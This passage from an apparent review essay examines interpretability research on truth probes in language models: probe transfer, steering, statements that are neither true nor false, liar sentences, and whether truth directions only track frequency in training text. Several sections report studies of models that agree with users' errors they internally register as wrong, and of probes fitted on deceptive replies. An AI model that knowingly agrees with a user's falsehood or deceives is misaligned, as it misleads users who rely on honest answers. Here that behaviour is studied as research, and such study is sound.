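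*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models register a user's error even when they agree with it. Pandey studied attention heads, the separate parts of a model's attention mechanism, in twelve models from five companies. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly when a user asserted a wrong answer to a trivia question. When Pandey disabled these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with users' errors 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. The model evidently uses these heads to avoid agreeing with users' errors, though it can judge facts without them.

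Simple probes in Pandey's study transferred between false statements and users' errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on a Gemma model. This doesn't directly contradict Ying and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different activations. Pandey read them at the end of the prompt, where the model might represent that the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues averaged them over the model's own reply. The model may represent the user's error without representing its own agreement as false. The questions also differed, and a model is more likely to defer to an expert on college physics than on trivia.

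Post-training may also affect how well truth probes detect sycophancy. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on four of the ordinary kinds, excluding the ethical items, and tested them on sycophancy. In the two Llama sizes they highlight, the AUROC was 0.74 for both base models, but 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They suggest that post-training makes models represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods, which might explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

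The difference appeared in the Qwen models too, but only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes' weights more tightly. Pandey's results count against the causal part of the suggestion, because further training cut sycophancy by 93% in one model and 46% in another, while transfer between the probes changed by less than 0.05.

### Found or built by the probe?

Ying and colleagues are right that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the model lacks a general direction. Probes fitted on affirmative sentences can rank negated ones backwards even when the model also has a direction that works for both. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a more extreme example. A model was meant to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Two probes were fitted on conversations with allies under slightly different system prompts, and both scored perfectly on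 new conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

But success after joint training doesn't show that the model has a general marker, because the probe can combine separate markers for each kind of truth. Suppose a model's activations had three numbers. The first is 1 for true definitions, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else. The second does the same for sums, and the third for moral claims. This model has three separate markers, but a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) would perfectly separate true from false statements of all three kinds, and joint training would find it.

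Leaving one kind of statement out of the training data would reveal the difference. Giving weight to the third number would not improve the fit of a probe trained only on definitions and sums. With weights (1, 1, 0), the probe would score every moral claim 0, for an AUROC of 0.5. If the model had a general marker, the same training would probably lead the probe to use it, and the probe would then work on moral claims.

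Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind, then tested it on new examples of the same kinds. This hardly matters for the five ordinary kinds, since probes fitted on one kind already worked on the others. For sycophancy and inverted expectations, however, the joint probe's success is the main evidence of generality, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's direction as a general marker or whether that direction is a combination that exists only in the probe.

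Other researchers have left whole tasks out of training, with mixed results. Azizian and colleagues fitted probes on every task except the one they tested and still found large drops in performance on every task. They also tried to replace the missing task's direction with a combination of the other tasks' directions, and did no better. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a related test with models trained to report whether they had just lied. After training on half of the types of lie, the models had an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. The lower scores are still well above chance, so different types of lie seem to have something in common, but much less than joint training suggests. Liu and colleagues may have had better results because they used many more datasets.

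The result of joint training also depends on the labels. When a prompt asks for a falsehood, Ying and colleagues label the false reply as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues label the true reply as honest. Each group fitted a linear probe to the same model with its own labels, and both probes were highly accurate. The model's activations evidently contain enough information to predict either set of labels, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show which of the two properties, if either, the model treats as truth.

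### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues offer more direct evidence for their spectrum by removing directions from the activations. They fit a probe on all kinds of statements and lying, subtract the part of the activations along the probe's direction, and fit another probe on what remains. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and the probe's direction is (1, 0), removing it leaves (0, 1). Each repetition gives a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

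The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the later directions also worked well on every kind. These results are not strong evidence for a general marker, because each probe had again trained on every kind and the procedure found five such directions. If a model had a single marker of truth, removing it should leave little for later probes to find. Several good directions at right angles suggest either that the information is spread out or that narrower signals can be combined in many ways.

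After removing these shared directions, along with some shared by smaller groups, Ying and colleagues fitted probes on one kind at a time. Most of these probes were accurate on their own kind and close to chance on the rest. The activations therefore contain differences between true and false statements that are specific to one kind. Some of these differences could come from how Ying and colleagues made each set, since a quirk shared by the training and test examples would produce the same results.

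In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed everything that lets a weighted-sum probe recognise truth in one ordinary kind of statement, then refitted the probes for the other kinds. The refitted probes still worked perfectly on their own kinds, but each now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. They used these results to estimate how many directions each group of kinds shares. Their model put the most weight on directions shared by three to six kinds, such as those shared by ethical, definitional and logical statements, rather than on a direction shared by all.

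That estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, including a preference for explanations with few groups, but it fits the poor transfer better than the claim that the probes missed a general direction. Ying and colleagues describe the structure as a patchwork and attribute some transfer failures to it, not only to a lack of variety in the training data.

### Steering with general and specific directions

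To find out whether the directions affect answers, Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed this quantity:

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer had been 10 times as likely as the wrong one, the first change would make it about 10.5 times as likely and the second about 9.3 times. The effects were about twice as large, on average, for specific directions when the model was already most confident, and close to zero when it had favoured the wrong answer, so steering adjusted the model's confidence but seldom changed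 which answer it favoured.

The specific directions that worked did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the probability of the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The expectation-inverted set can't be the cause, because they left it out when they fitted the directions for this experiment.

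Ying and colleagues also consider that a general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that the model may use only the specific ones, as in the example with three numbers, where the general marker exists only in the probe. This would explain the poor steering and the failures when researchers leave out a task. But all the steering questions were factual, which favours directions learned from facts. Such small effects also need to be compared with the effects of equally large shifts in random directions, which the paper doesn't report.

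### The verdict on the five tests

| Test | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Passed for the five ordinary kinds | Probes fitted on one kind worked on the others without further training |
| New sentence forms | Partial pass | Probes worked on moral verdicts and some deceptive replies, but not on sycophantic ones |
| Separation from rival properties | Failed for compliance; not tested for majority opinion | Probes scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, where a truth probe would score 0 |
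| Use by the model | Weak evidence for specific directions; failed for the general one | Specific directions slightly favoured correct answers, and the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones |
| True versus believed | Not passed | On sycophancy, probes scored close to the 0.5 expected of a marker of the user's opinion |

The information claim now extends to definitions, logic, fiction and common moral judgements. Transfer among these kinds of truth supports the general representation claim well, but that support doesn't extend to sycophancy or inverted expectations, where the generality may come from the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a probe on conflicts between truth and instructions, using truth-based labels. That probe is a better starting point than one fitted on every type of lie with expectation-based labels.

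## Statements that are neither true nor false

Most of the truth probes described so far can only place a statement somewhere between true and false. If every test statement is one or the other, such a probe can get a perfect score by detecting only truth or only falsehood, and the test can't show which. Statements that are neither true nor false can show the difference, because a probe that detects only truth would group them with the false statements, while a probe that detects only falsehood would group them with the true ones.

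"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither true nor false, because both names are invented. A probe that detects only signs of truth labels the sentence false, and one that detects only signs of falsehood labels it true, because neither detects any signs. A probe that responds to names that often occur together would also label it false, since these names do not. All three probes could still separate true from false statements about real cities perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

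### Three assumptions about truth probes

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject three assumptions behind earlier probes, including that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single scale, so that weak support for a statement means strong support for its negation. A model that has never encountered the name "Staakess" has little support for a statement about Staakess or for its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports the negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise.

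Another assumption is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no basis for marking it false. Another objection is to reading only the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false before "Latvia", and the information may not be fully preserved at the end of the sentence. This objection has less force against Marks and Tegmark, who checked that activations at the end of a statement affected their model's answers.

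On this definition, "neither" describes a gap in the model's knowledge, which is different from a statement lacking a truth value. Napoleon had either an even or an odd number of hairs when he died, though nobody knows which. Philosophers also disagree about whether sentences with empty names lack a truth value. Bertrand Russell's theory makes the sentence about Staakess false, while P. F. Strawson's makes it neither true nor false.

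### Inventing cities, drugs and words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, with affirmative and negated statements in roughly equal numbers:

| Topic | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Medical uses | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
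| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

They invented names with a program that counts which short runs of letters follow one another in real names, then generates new names with similar patterns. They started with 500 invented city names, removed any they found in a geographical database or through a web search, and kept 219. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses names generated in a similar way, acknowledges that nobody can guarantee such names are absent from a model's training data. It treats the statements as deliberately unfamiliar claims, which seems right.

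### A probe that can abstain

The new probe combines three weighted-sum probes, one each for true, false and "neither" statements, and each separates its class from the other two. The fitting procedure considers every token in a statement and picks out the most informative ones. A formula then turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The probe computes how badly each label fits:

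misfit = (1 − (probability of this label − highest probability of another label)) / 2

This gives misfits of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 for true, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for false and (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 for neither. The probe compares each with the misfits of the correct labels on a separate set of statements, and keeps a label if more than about 10% of those misfits are at least as high as the label's own. If it keeps exactly one label, it outputs that label. Otherwise it abstains. This method, called conformal prediction, keeps the correct label at least 90% of the time on average if new statements resemble the ones used for comparison.

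Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They graded the probes with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect sorting into three classes and 0 for guessing. The new probe scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on statements about cities when it could abstain. When it had to label every statement, it averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medical uses and 0.87 on definitions.

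They also added conformal prediction to older probes, including Marks and Tegmark's, and counted a statement as "neither" unless conformal prediction kept exactly one of the labels "true" and "false". Marks and Tegmark's probe scored only 0.60 to 0.80 on the cities dataset, but this doesn't mean that it was bad at telling true from false. A probe that separated true from false perfectly, and split the invented statements evenly between the two, would score only about 0.66. The older probe was also fitted without any invented statements, while the new one was fitted with them.

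In one Llama model, the probe gave most statements about invented cities scores typical of true or false statements, instead of abstaining. A confident score is therefore poor evidence that a model has a settled answer. This is a problem for Kaiser and Enderby's study of sentience, because their probes had no option for claims that are neither true nor false, so a low score for a claim of sentience might come from a model that represents the claim as neither.

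The models' own answers were less accurate than the new probe's. On a multiple-choice version of the task, the best model scored 0.82 on cities but only 0.35 on definitions, and it called too many statements false.

### A third signal, or unfamiliar names?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that statements that are neither true nor false have their own signal. If the encoding were symmetric, the direction that picks out true statements should be exactly opposite to the one that picks out false statements, but they found that the two were much less opposed. They calculated an "effective rank" of 1.93 for the pair, where a single shared axis would give 1 and two perpendicular directions of equal length would give 2.

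A simpler arrangement would give the same result. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 when the model has no information either way. The second is 1 for familiar names and 0 for unfamiliar ones. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements about invented names at (0, 0). The direction that separates true statements from the rest by the widest margin is (1, 1), and the one for false statements is (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites in this model and its signal for "neither" is just low familiarity.

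The new probe transfers well between topics, but it could still be responding to unfamiliar names, because the invented names are unfamiliar in all three datasets. Without the option to abstain, its average score on topics outside its training data ranged from 0.62, when fitted on cities and tested on medical uses, to 0.90, when fitted on definitions and tested on cities.

A better control would state in the prompt that Staakess is a city in Marbate. The names would still look odd, but the test sentence would be true according to the prompt, so a probe that tracks "neither" should no longer classify it that way. Researchers could also use familiar names in claims that nobody can settle, such as the one about Napoleon's hair.

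To test whether models use the truth direction, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations towards or away from truth. They measured the following effect:

effect = (change in log P(correct) when shifted towards truth − change when shifted away) − (the same difference for random tokens)

The new probe's direction had a statistically significant effect in 41 of 48 combinations of model and topic, compared with 24 for Marks and Tegmark's. This shows that the direction affects the output, but not that it works as a marker of truth. The count includes significant effects of either sign, so a shift towards truth that made "Latvia" less likely would also count as a success. The comparison was with random tokens, so a shift that made every country's name more likely could count too. Comparing "Latvia" with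 "Estonia" would be a stronger test.

### Relabelling fiction and inventions as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked how much a probe depends on where researchers put statements that are neither true nor false. They added fictional statements, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations. They fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled one of the other kinds as true and fitted the probe again. The table gives the share of genuinely true statements whose verdict changed, across 16 models:

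| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medical uses | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| All fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Only those true in the story | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Relabelling the invented definitions also changed the probe's direction, often making it nearly perpendicular to the original. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference between invented and fictional statements to familiarity. On their account, a model's training data contains enough about Bikini Bottom for the model to represent it as fiction, while invented statements resemble ordinary factual claims.

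Only the labels changed, not the models, so these figures describe how easily a probe can group each kind of statement with the true ones. That depends largely on how far the statements' activations are from those for true statements. In the city data, the average distance was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. A probe can put a distant cluster on the other side of its boundary with little effect on its other classifications. For cities and medical uses, relabelling fiction changed even fewer classifications than relabelling random numbers.

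The 40.6% also needs some caution because there were about 3,500 invented definitions and only 2,500 true ones, so most of the definitions labelled "true" after relabelling were invented. The number of relabelled definitions can't be the whole explanation, since relabelling about 2,450 fictional ones had a much smaller effect. But when Dies and colleagues extended the work to 21 models, the probe almost always stopped accepting less than 10% of the truths it had previously accepted, compared with about 47% for invented definitions in the original experiment. Invented statements still often caused more changes than fictional ones on medical uses and definitions, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

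### Liar sentences

A probe will misclassify some sentences however well researchers choose its training data. One example is the sentence "The probe scores the sentence in row 12 below 0.5", when it appears in row 12 of the test file and a score below 0.5 counts as a verdict of false.

- If the probe scores the sentence below 0.5, the sentence is true, and the probe has called it false.
- If the probe scores it at 0.5 or above, the sentence is false, and the probe has called it true.

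Either way, the probe is wrong. A third label, "neither", would help with this sentence only by letting the probe avoid a verdict. It wouldn't help with "The probe does not label this sentence true", because that sentence is true if the probe labels it "neither".

The sentence in row 12 is an ordinary claim about a program's output, unlike the classic liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value. Once the probe has run, a person or a second probe can judge the row 12 sentence correctly.

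The argument shows that no probe can be right about every sentence, but it doesn't show that a model lacks a concept of truth. People can't be right about every sentence either. If someone asks Ana whether "Ana will not answer 'true' to this question" is true, she can't give a correct answer, though she may understand why. Her explanation would be much better evidence of a concept of truth than her answer.

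The problem is less severe if a system assigns probabilities to sentences instead of labelling each one true or false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies an idealised reasoner that assigns such probabilities and revises them each day. Some of the sentences are true exactly when the reasoner gives them a probability below 50% that day. The reasoner's probabilities for these sentences approach 50%, so it does not remain confidently wrong about them.

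There is also some experimental evidence on how language models handle sentences that refer to one another's truth. Suppose A claims that B is right, B claims that C is wrong, and C claims that A is wrong but B is right. This has exactly one solution, in which A and B are right and C is wrong, even though it looks like a paradox. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four models 56 circular puzzles, each with exactly one solution. Each puzzle had a twin with the same solution but no circle, because Bae had replaced some of the references with the constants "TRUE" or "FALSE".

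The models wrongly called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than their twins. Truth directions fitted on arithmetic partly recovered the answers to the twins (AUROC 0.69 to 0.85) but did no better than chance on the circular puzzles (0.44 to 0.51). The directions were applied before the models wrote any reasoning, so the models had probably not yet worked out the answers. The errors were about as common when Bae replaced references to truth with switches that were on or off, which suggests that the models struggle with circular dependence rather than with truth.

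One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, also judged a small set of sentences in everyday language. It called every liar sentence inconsistent and every version of "This sentence is true" underdetermined, which is correct because that sentence could consistently be either true or false. These answers are more sophisticated than calling every odd sentence false. However, liar sentences are a standard textbook example, so the model may have learned the answers from its training text.

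### The verdict on the five tests

| Test | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Partial pass | The three-way probe's average scores on new topics ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 |
| New sentence forms | Partial pass | Directions fitted on arithmetic worked moderately well on puzzles without circles, but not on circular ones |
| Separation from rival properties | Not passed | Marks and Tegmark's probe confidently sorted invented statements into true and false, and the three-way probe may detect unfamiliar names |
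| Use by the model | Weak evidence | Steering affected correct continuations differently from random tokens, but the test counted effects in either direction |
| True versus believed | Not tested | No statement separated what is true from what someone believes |

These results extend the information claim, since a probe can also recover from a model's activations whether a statement is about real or invented things. They don't yet show that models represent a statement as neither true nor false, because every statement about invented things in the three datasets also contains unfamiliar names.

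## A simpler explanation: agreement with frequent text

The three-way probe may only have been detecting unfamiliar names, and a similar doubt applies to truth directions in general. A language model learns that Paris is in France because its training text pairs the two far more often than it pairs Paris with Japan. A direction that separates true from false statements might only track whether a statement matches the most frequent pairing in the training text.

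Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give the most exact form of this simpler explanation, though they offer it as an account of how truth directions arise, not as an objection to them. They built a model small enough to trace each number in its computation. The model developed a truth direction even though nothing in its training data distinguished true statements from frequent ones.

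### True statements keep company

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

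They support this with figures from a collection of documents in which annotators had judged whether each event happened. Of the events with a definite label, 2.1% were labeled "certain-false". If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both have this label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that.

The labels record whether an event happened according to the article, not whether the article is right. For *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to go by the text alone. If an article correctly reports that a bridge did not collapse, the collapse is labelled certain-false, though the article contains nothing untrue. If an article wrongly reports a collapse, the collapse is labelled certain-true. So the figures show that events reported as not having happened cluster together, not that false statements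 do. Ravfogel and colleagues also call the documents news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took them from Wikipedia for *MAVEN*, which makes them a poor place to look for clusters of false statements.

The hypothesis is still plausible, since conspiracy websites and encyclopedias both exist. It just has little direct evidence behind it.

### What the first fact is worth

In the artificial training data, each sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct; otherwise, both are random. The first pair therefore almost always shows whether the second attribute will be correct.

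To see what this is worth, suppose a model has memorised every correct pair, and there are *n* possible attributes, where *n* is large. The prediction error for a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the memorised attribute a probability of ρ and spreading the other 1 − ρ over all the attributes. A model that uses the first pair can put everything on the memorised attribute after a true pair, and spread its probability evenly after a false one. Their errors on the last token are:

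| Model | Error when the sequence is true | Error when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first pair | −log₂ ρ | log₂ n − log₂ (1 − ρ) |
| Uses the first pair | 0 | log₂ n |

True sequences make up a share ρ of the data and false ones a share 1 − ρ. Averaging each row with these weights and subtracting the second from the first removes log₂ n and leaves:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

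This is the binary entropy of ρ, and it is the most a model can save. When half the sequences are true, the saving is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit per sequence. When 80% are true, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. At 99%, the share Ravfogel and colleagues used in most of their experiments, it is only 0.08 bits. Training still rewards a model for tracking truth when falsehoods are rare, but only slightly.

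### How a mismatch becomes a direction

The simplest version of the model has one layer, and its attention mechanism gives equal weight to every token so far. After training, the subject "France" adds its memorised attribute, Paris, and a negative copy of itself to the activations. The attribute "Paris" adds its matching subject, France, and a negative copy of itself. These four terms cancel completely when the pair is correct and not at all when it is wrong.

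Suppose the list has five numbers. The first is always 1, and the other four stand for France, Italy, Paris and Rome:

| Pair | Activations | Length | First number after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| France, Rome | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Italy, Paris | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.45 |

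No weighted-sum probe can separate true from false using the activations in the second column. The two false pairs average to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is also the activation vector of each true pair, so a probe that scores one false pair below the true ones must score the other above them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for their model in general.

Normalisation then divides each list by its length, so that all the lists have the same length. Language models do this routinely to keep their numbers within a manageable range. Here it shrinks the first number from 1 to 0.45 for false pairs and leaves it unchanged for true ones. A probe that reads only the first number can now sort all four pairs correctly with a threshold of 0.7.

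Normalisation also changes the model's prediction. The second subject adds its own memorised attribute to the list. After a true pair, the list contains little else, so the model predicts this attribute confidently. After a false pair, the leftovers from the mismatch take up much of the fixed length. They include the first subject's memorised attribute, which is now exactly as large as the second's, so the prediction is much less certain. The signal that a probe can read therefore also reduces the model's prediction error.

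### Two phases of training, and a check on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and sequences that were true 99% of the time. The model memorised the pairs within the first 1,000 batches of training data and predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. A truth direction appeared fairly abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. As in the simpler version, probes did better than always guessing the more common label only after normalisation.

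The truth direction appeared later when a larger share of sequences were true, as one would expect, since tracking truth then improves prediction less. It still appeared when 99.9% were true, but not at 100%. Oddly, in the simplest version of the model, which has fixed attention, it appeared even at 100%, where tracking truth didn't improve prediction at all. The comparison there seems to be a by-product of memorising the pairs, so even in the toy model, the tendency of true statements to occur together may not fully explain the truth direction.

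The two phases also appeared in small but more conventional models that learned from English sentences, one relation at a time, such as where people work. Ravfogel and colleagues did not settle whether a direction learned from one relation would work on another. This is a large gap, because transfer between topics is the main evidence that larger models have a general marker of truth. Nobody has shown that the mechanism allows such transfer, though it should, since a mismatch makes the list longer whatever the subject.

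In Llama-3-8B, a model with ordinary training, they found the effect of context that the hypothesis predicts. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the figures from Wikipedia, because a model would be unlikely to learn this behavior if falsehoods were scattered at random in its training text.

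They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published it at many stages of training. The probe had to tell whether the statements earlier in a prompt were true or false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

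Memory and separation grew together here, with no clear gap between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. So the toy model shows that a truth direction can arise this way, but not that the directions in large models did.

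### "True" means "frequent"

In the toy data, the correct attribute is the one that most often follows the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the truth that probes find in pretrained models as consistency with most of the training examples. If their sequences had paired France with Rome 99% of the time, the model would have memorised Rome, and "France Paris" would have caused the mismatch. The direction would have separated the two kinds of sequence just as cleanly, but with "France Paris" on the false side.

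Entropy and sameness also varied together in the pigeons' 16-icon displays, until a test with two different icons separated them. The entropy account also predicted that birds would learn more slowly with fewer icons on the screen, and *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that they did. Llama's loss of confidence supports the frequency account, but no comparable test shows that the marker matches frequency when frequency and truth conflict. The toy data can't provide that test because frequency and truth are the same property there.

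The toy model also has a point in its favour, because it compares the attribute it has memorised with the one in its input, and its activations depend on whether the two match. The pigeons showed no sign of comparing two particular items when there were 16 icons.

Marks and Tegmark's controls for likely text don't rule out this explanation. "Paris is not in Japan" is unlikely text, but a model could mark it as true by retrieving France, finding that Japan doesn't match, and reversing the result because of the "not". The model would then be combining agreement with a frequent pairing and a simple rule for negation. The tests by von Klinski and colleagues don't rule it out either. They made the wrong answer more likely by putting examples in the prompt, so the true answer was still the most frequent one in training.

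Arithmetic is harder for the frequency account to explain. Hardly anyone has written "48,713 + 35,629 = 84,342", so a model that marks it as true can't be relying on how often that sum appeared in its training text. A defender would have to say that the marker shows agreement with whatever rule the model has learned, and that the model learned the rule that fits most of its training text.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which rules models learn, by training them from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Comparing the right answer with a single wrong one would be misleading. If wrong answers take ten forms, a model that merely copies the frequencies gives the right answer 50% and each wrong one 5%, and seems to prefer the truth. Krestnikov therefore used the right answer's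 share of the total:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong answer)

A model that only copied the frequencies would now give right answers a share of exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave right answers a share of 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49% for answers of equal length, so the model had no preference. When answers from the false rule outnumbered right ones by three to two, models favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at four to one, they did so in 90%. These models are tiny by current standards, and they slightly preferred the truth to one false rule of a different kind. But the results suggest that training favours what is frequent and regular, and that it favours true statements because they are usually both.

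### Familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar wording

Familiarity is an even simpler explanation than agreement with the most frequent answer. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him often mentions Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated errors like this from blind guesses about obscure people. They blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If it changed by more than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a strong association.

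For a Llama model, existing error-detection methods worked well on the guesses, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on the errors that came from strong associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true.

That is good evidence that these detectors don't track truth itself. It is weaker evidence that they don't track what the model *takes* to be true, because the model had just answered "Chicago", and a detector that tracked this would presumably score "Chicago" high as well. The informative cases would be ones where the model answers "Honolulu" despite a strong association with Chicago.

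In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made statements look less like training text without changing their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model gives the tokens of a text low probabilities. For models whose training text is public, they checked that perplexity corresponds to how often a statement's phrases occur in that text.

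Haller and colleagues found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened with ten models and four sets of questions, and the largest model, with 70 billion weights, had the largest drop. Because they fitted new probes to each altered set of statements, they could rule out the possibility that the old probes had simply failed to transfer. They concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to training text.

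Some of their own results don't fit that conclusion very well:

- Negating the statements did no harm, which suggests that the trouble with "not" in the earliest experiments lay in the probes.
- Translation did more damage than its effect on perplexity would predict, since it hardly raised perplexity at all.
- Subjects that were closer to the training text to begin with were not more robust. Questions on American history suffered badly, while those on electrical engineering held up.

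Typos may also have this effect because they make a sentence harder to understand. When Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each altered statement was true, its answers also got worse, somewhat faster than the probes did. They found the same decline on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered those questions in their original wording. The experiment shows that models become worse at telling true statements from false ones when the wording is strange, but it does not establish whether the marker stands for truth or for frequency.

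### Does a humble origin matter?

Ravfogel and colleagues remark that a truth direction can arise without any built-in semantics. Concluding from this that the direction isn't about truth would be what Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological debunking, which uses a system's history to explain away an apparent mental capacity. They point out that such an argument works only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and is also the better of the two. An explanation in terms of neurons doesn't usually compete with one in terms of beliefs. In the same way, an account of how a model came to have a marker doesn't compete with the claim that the marker marks truth. A child also learns where Paris is mainly from what people around them say most often, and we don't conclude that the child only has opinions about what people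 say.

This seems right about origins, but the frequency account can also be a claim about content: that the marker stands for "agrees with most of the text" and would follow the text even if the text were wrong. That claim does compete with the claim that the marker stands for truth. If frequency and truth always coincided in training, then training selected for both, and we can't use the training history to determine which one the marker stands for. For the same reason, a purely causal theory couldn't determine whether the frog's neural state was about flies or about flies and bees.

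### What would separate truth from frequency

The two accounts predict different results when a falsehood appears more often in the training text than the corresponding truth, but the model knows the truth. Researchers could test this on some models because their training text is searchable. They would count how often each version of a claim appears, keep the claims that the model answers correctly even though the false version is more frequent, and apply a probe fitted on ordinary facts. The AUROC should be near 1 if the probe tracks truth and near 0 if it tracks frequency.

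*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) comes fairly close to this, using answers instead of probes. It describes giving a model examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then testing it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that had learned what sounds true, rather than what is true, would do badly. Over the course of pre-training, models swung back and forth between the two patterns, with no steady improvement. But what sounds true can differ from what is frequent, since people like to repeat surprising facts, so it would still be necessary to count how often the claims appear in the training text.

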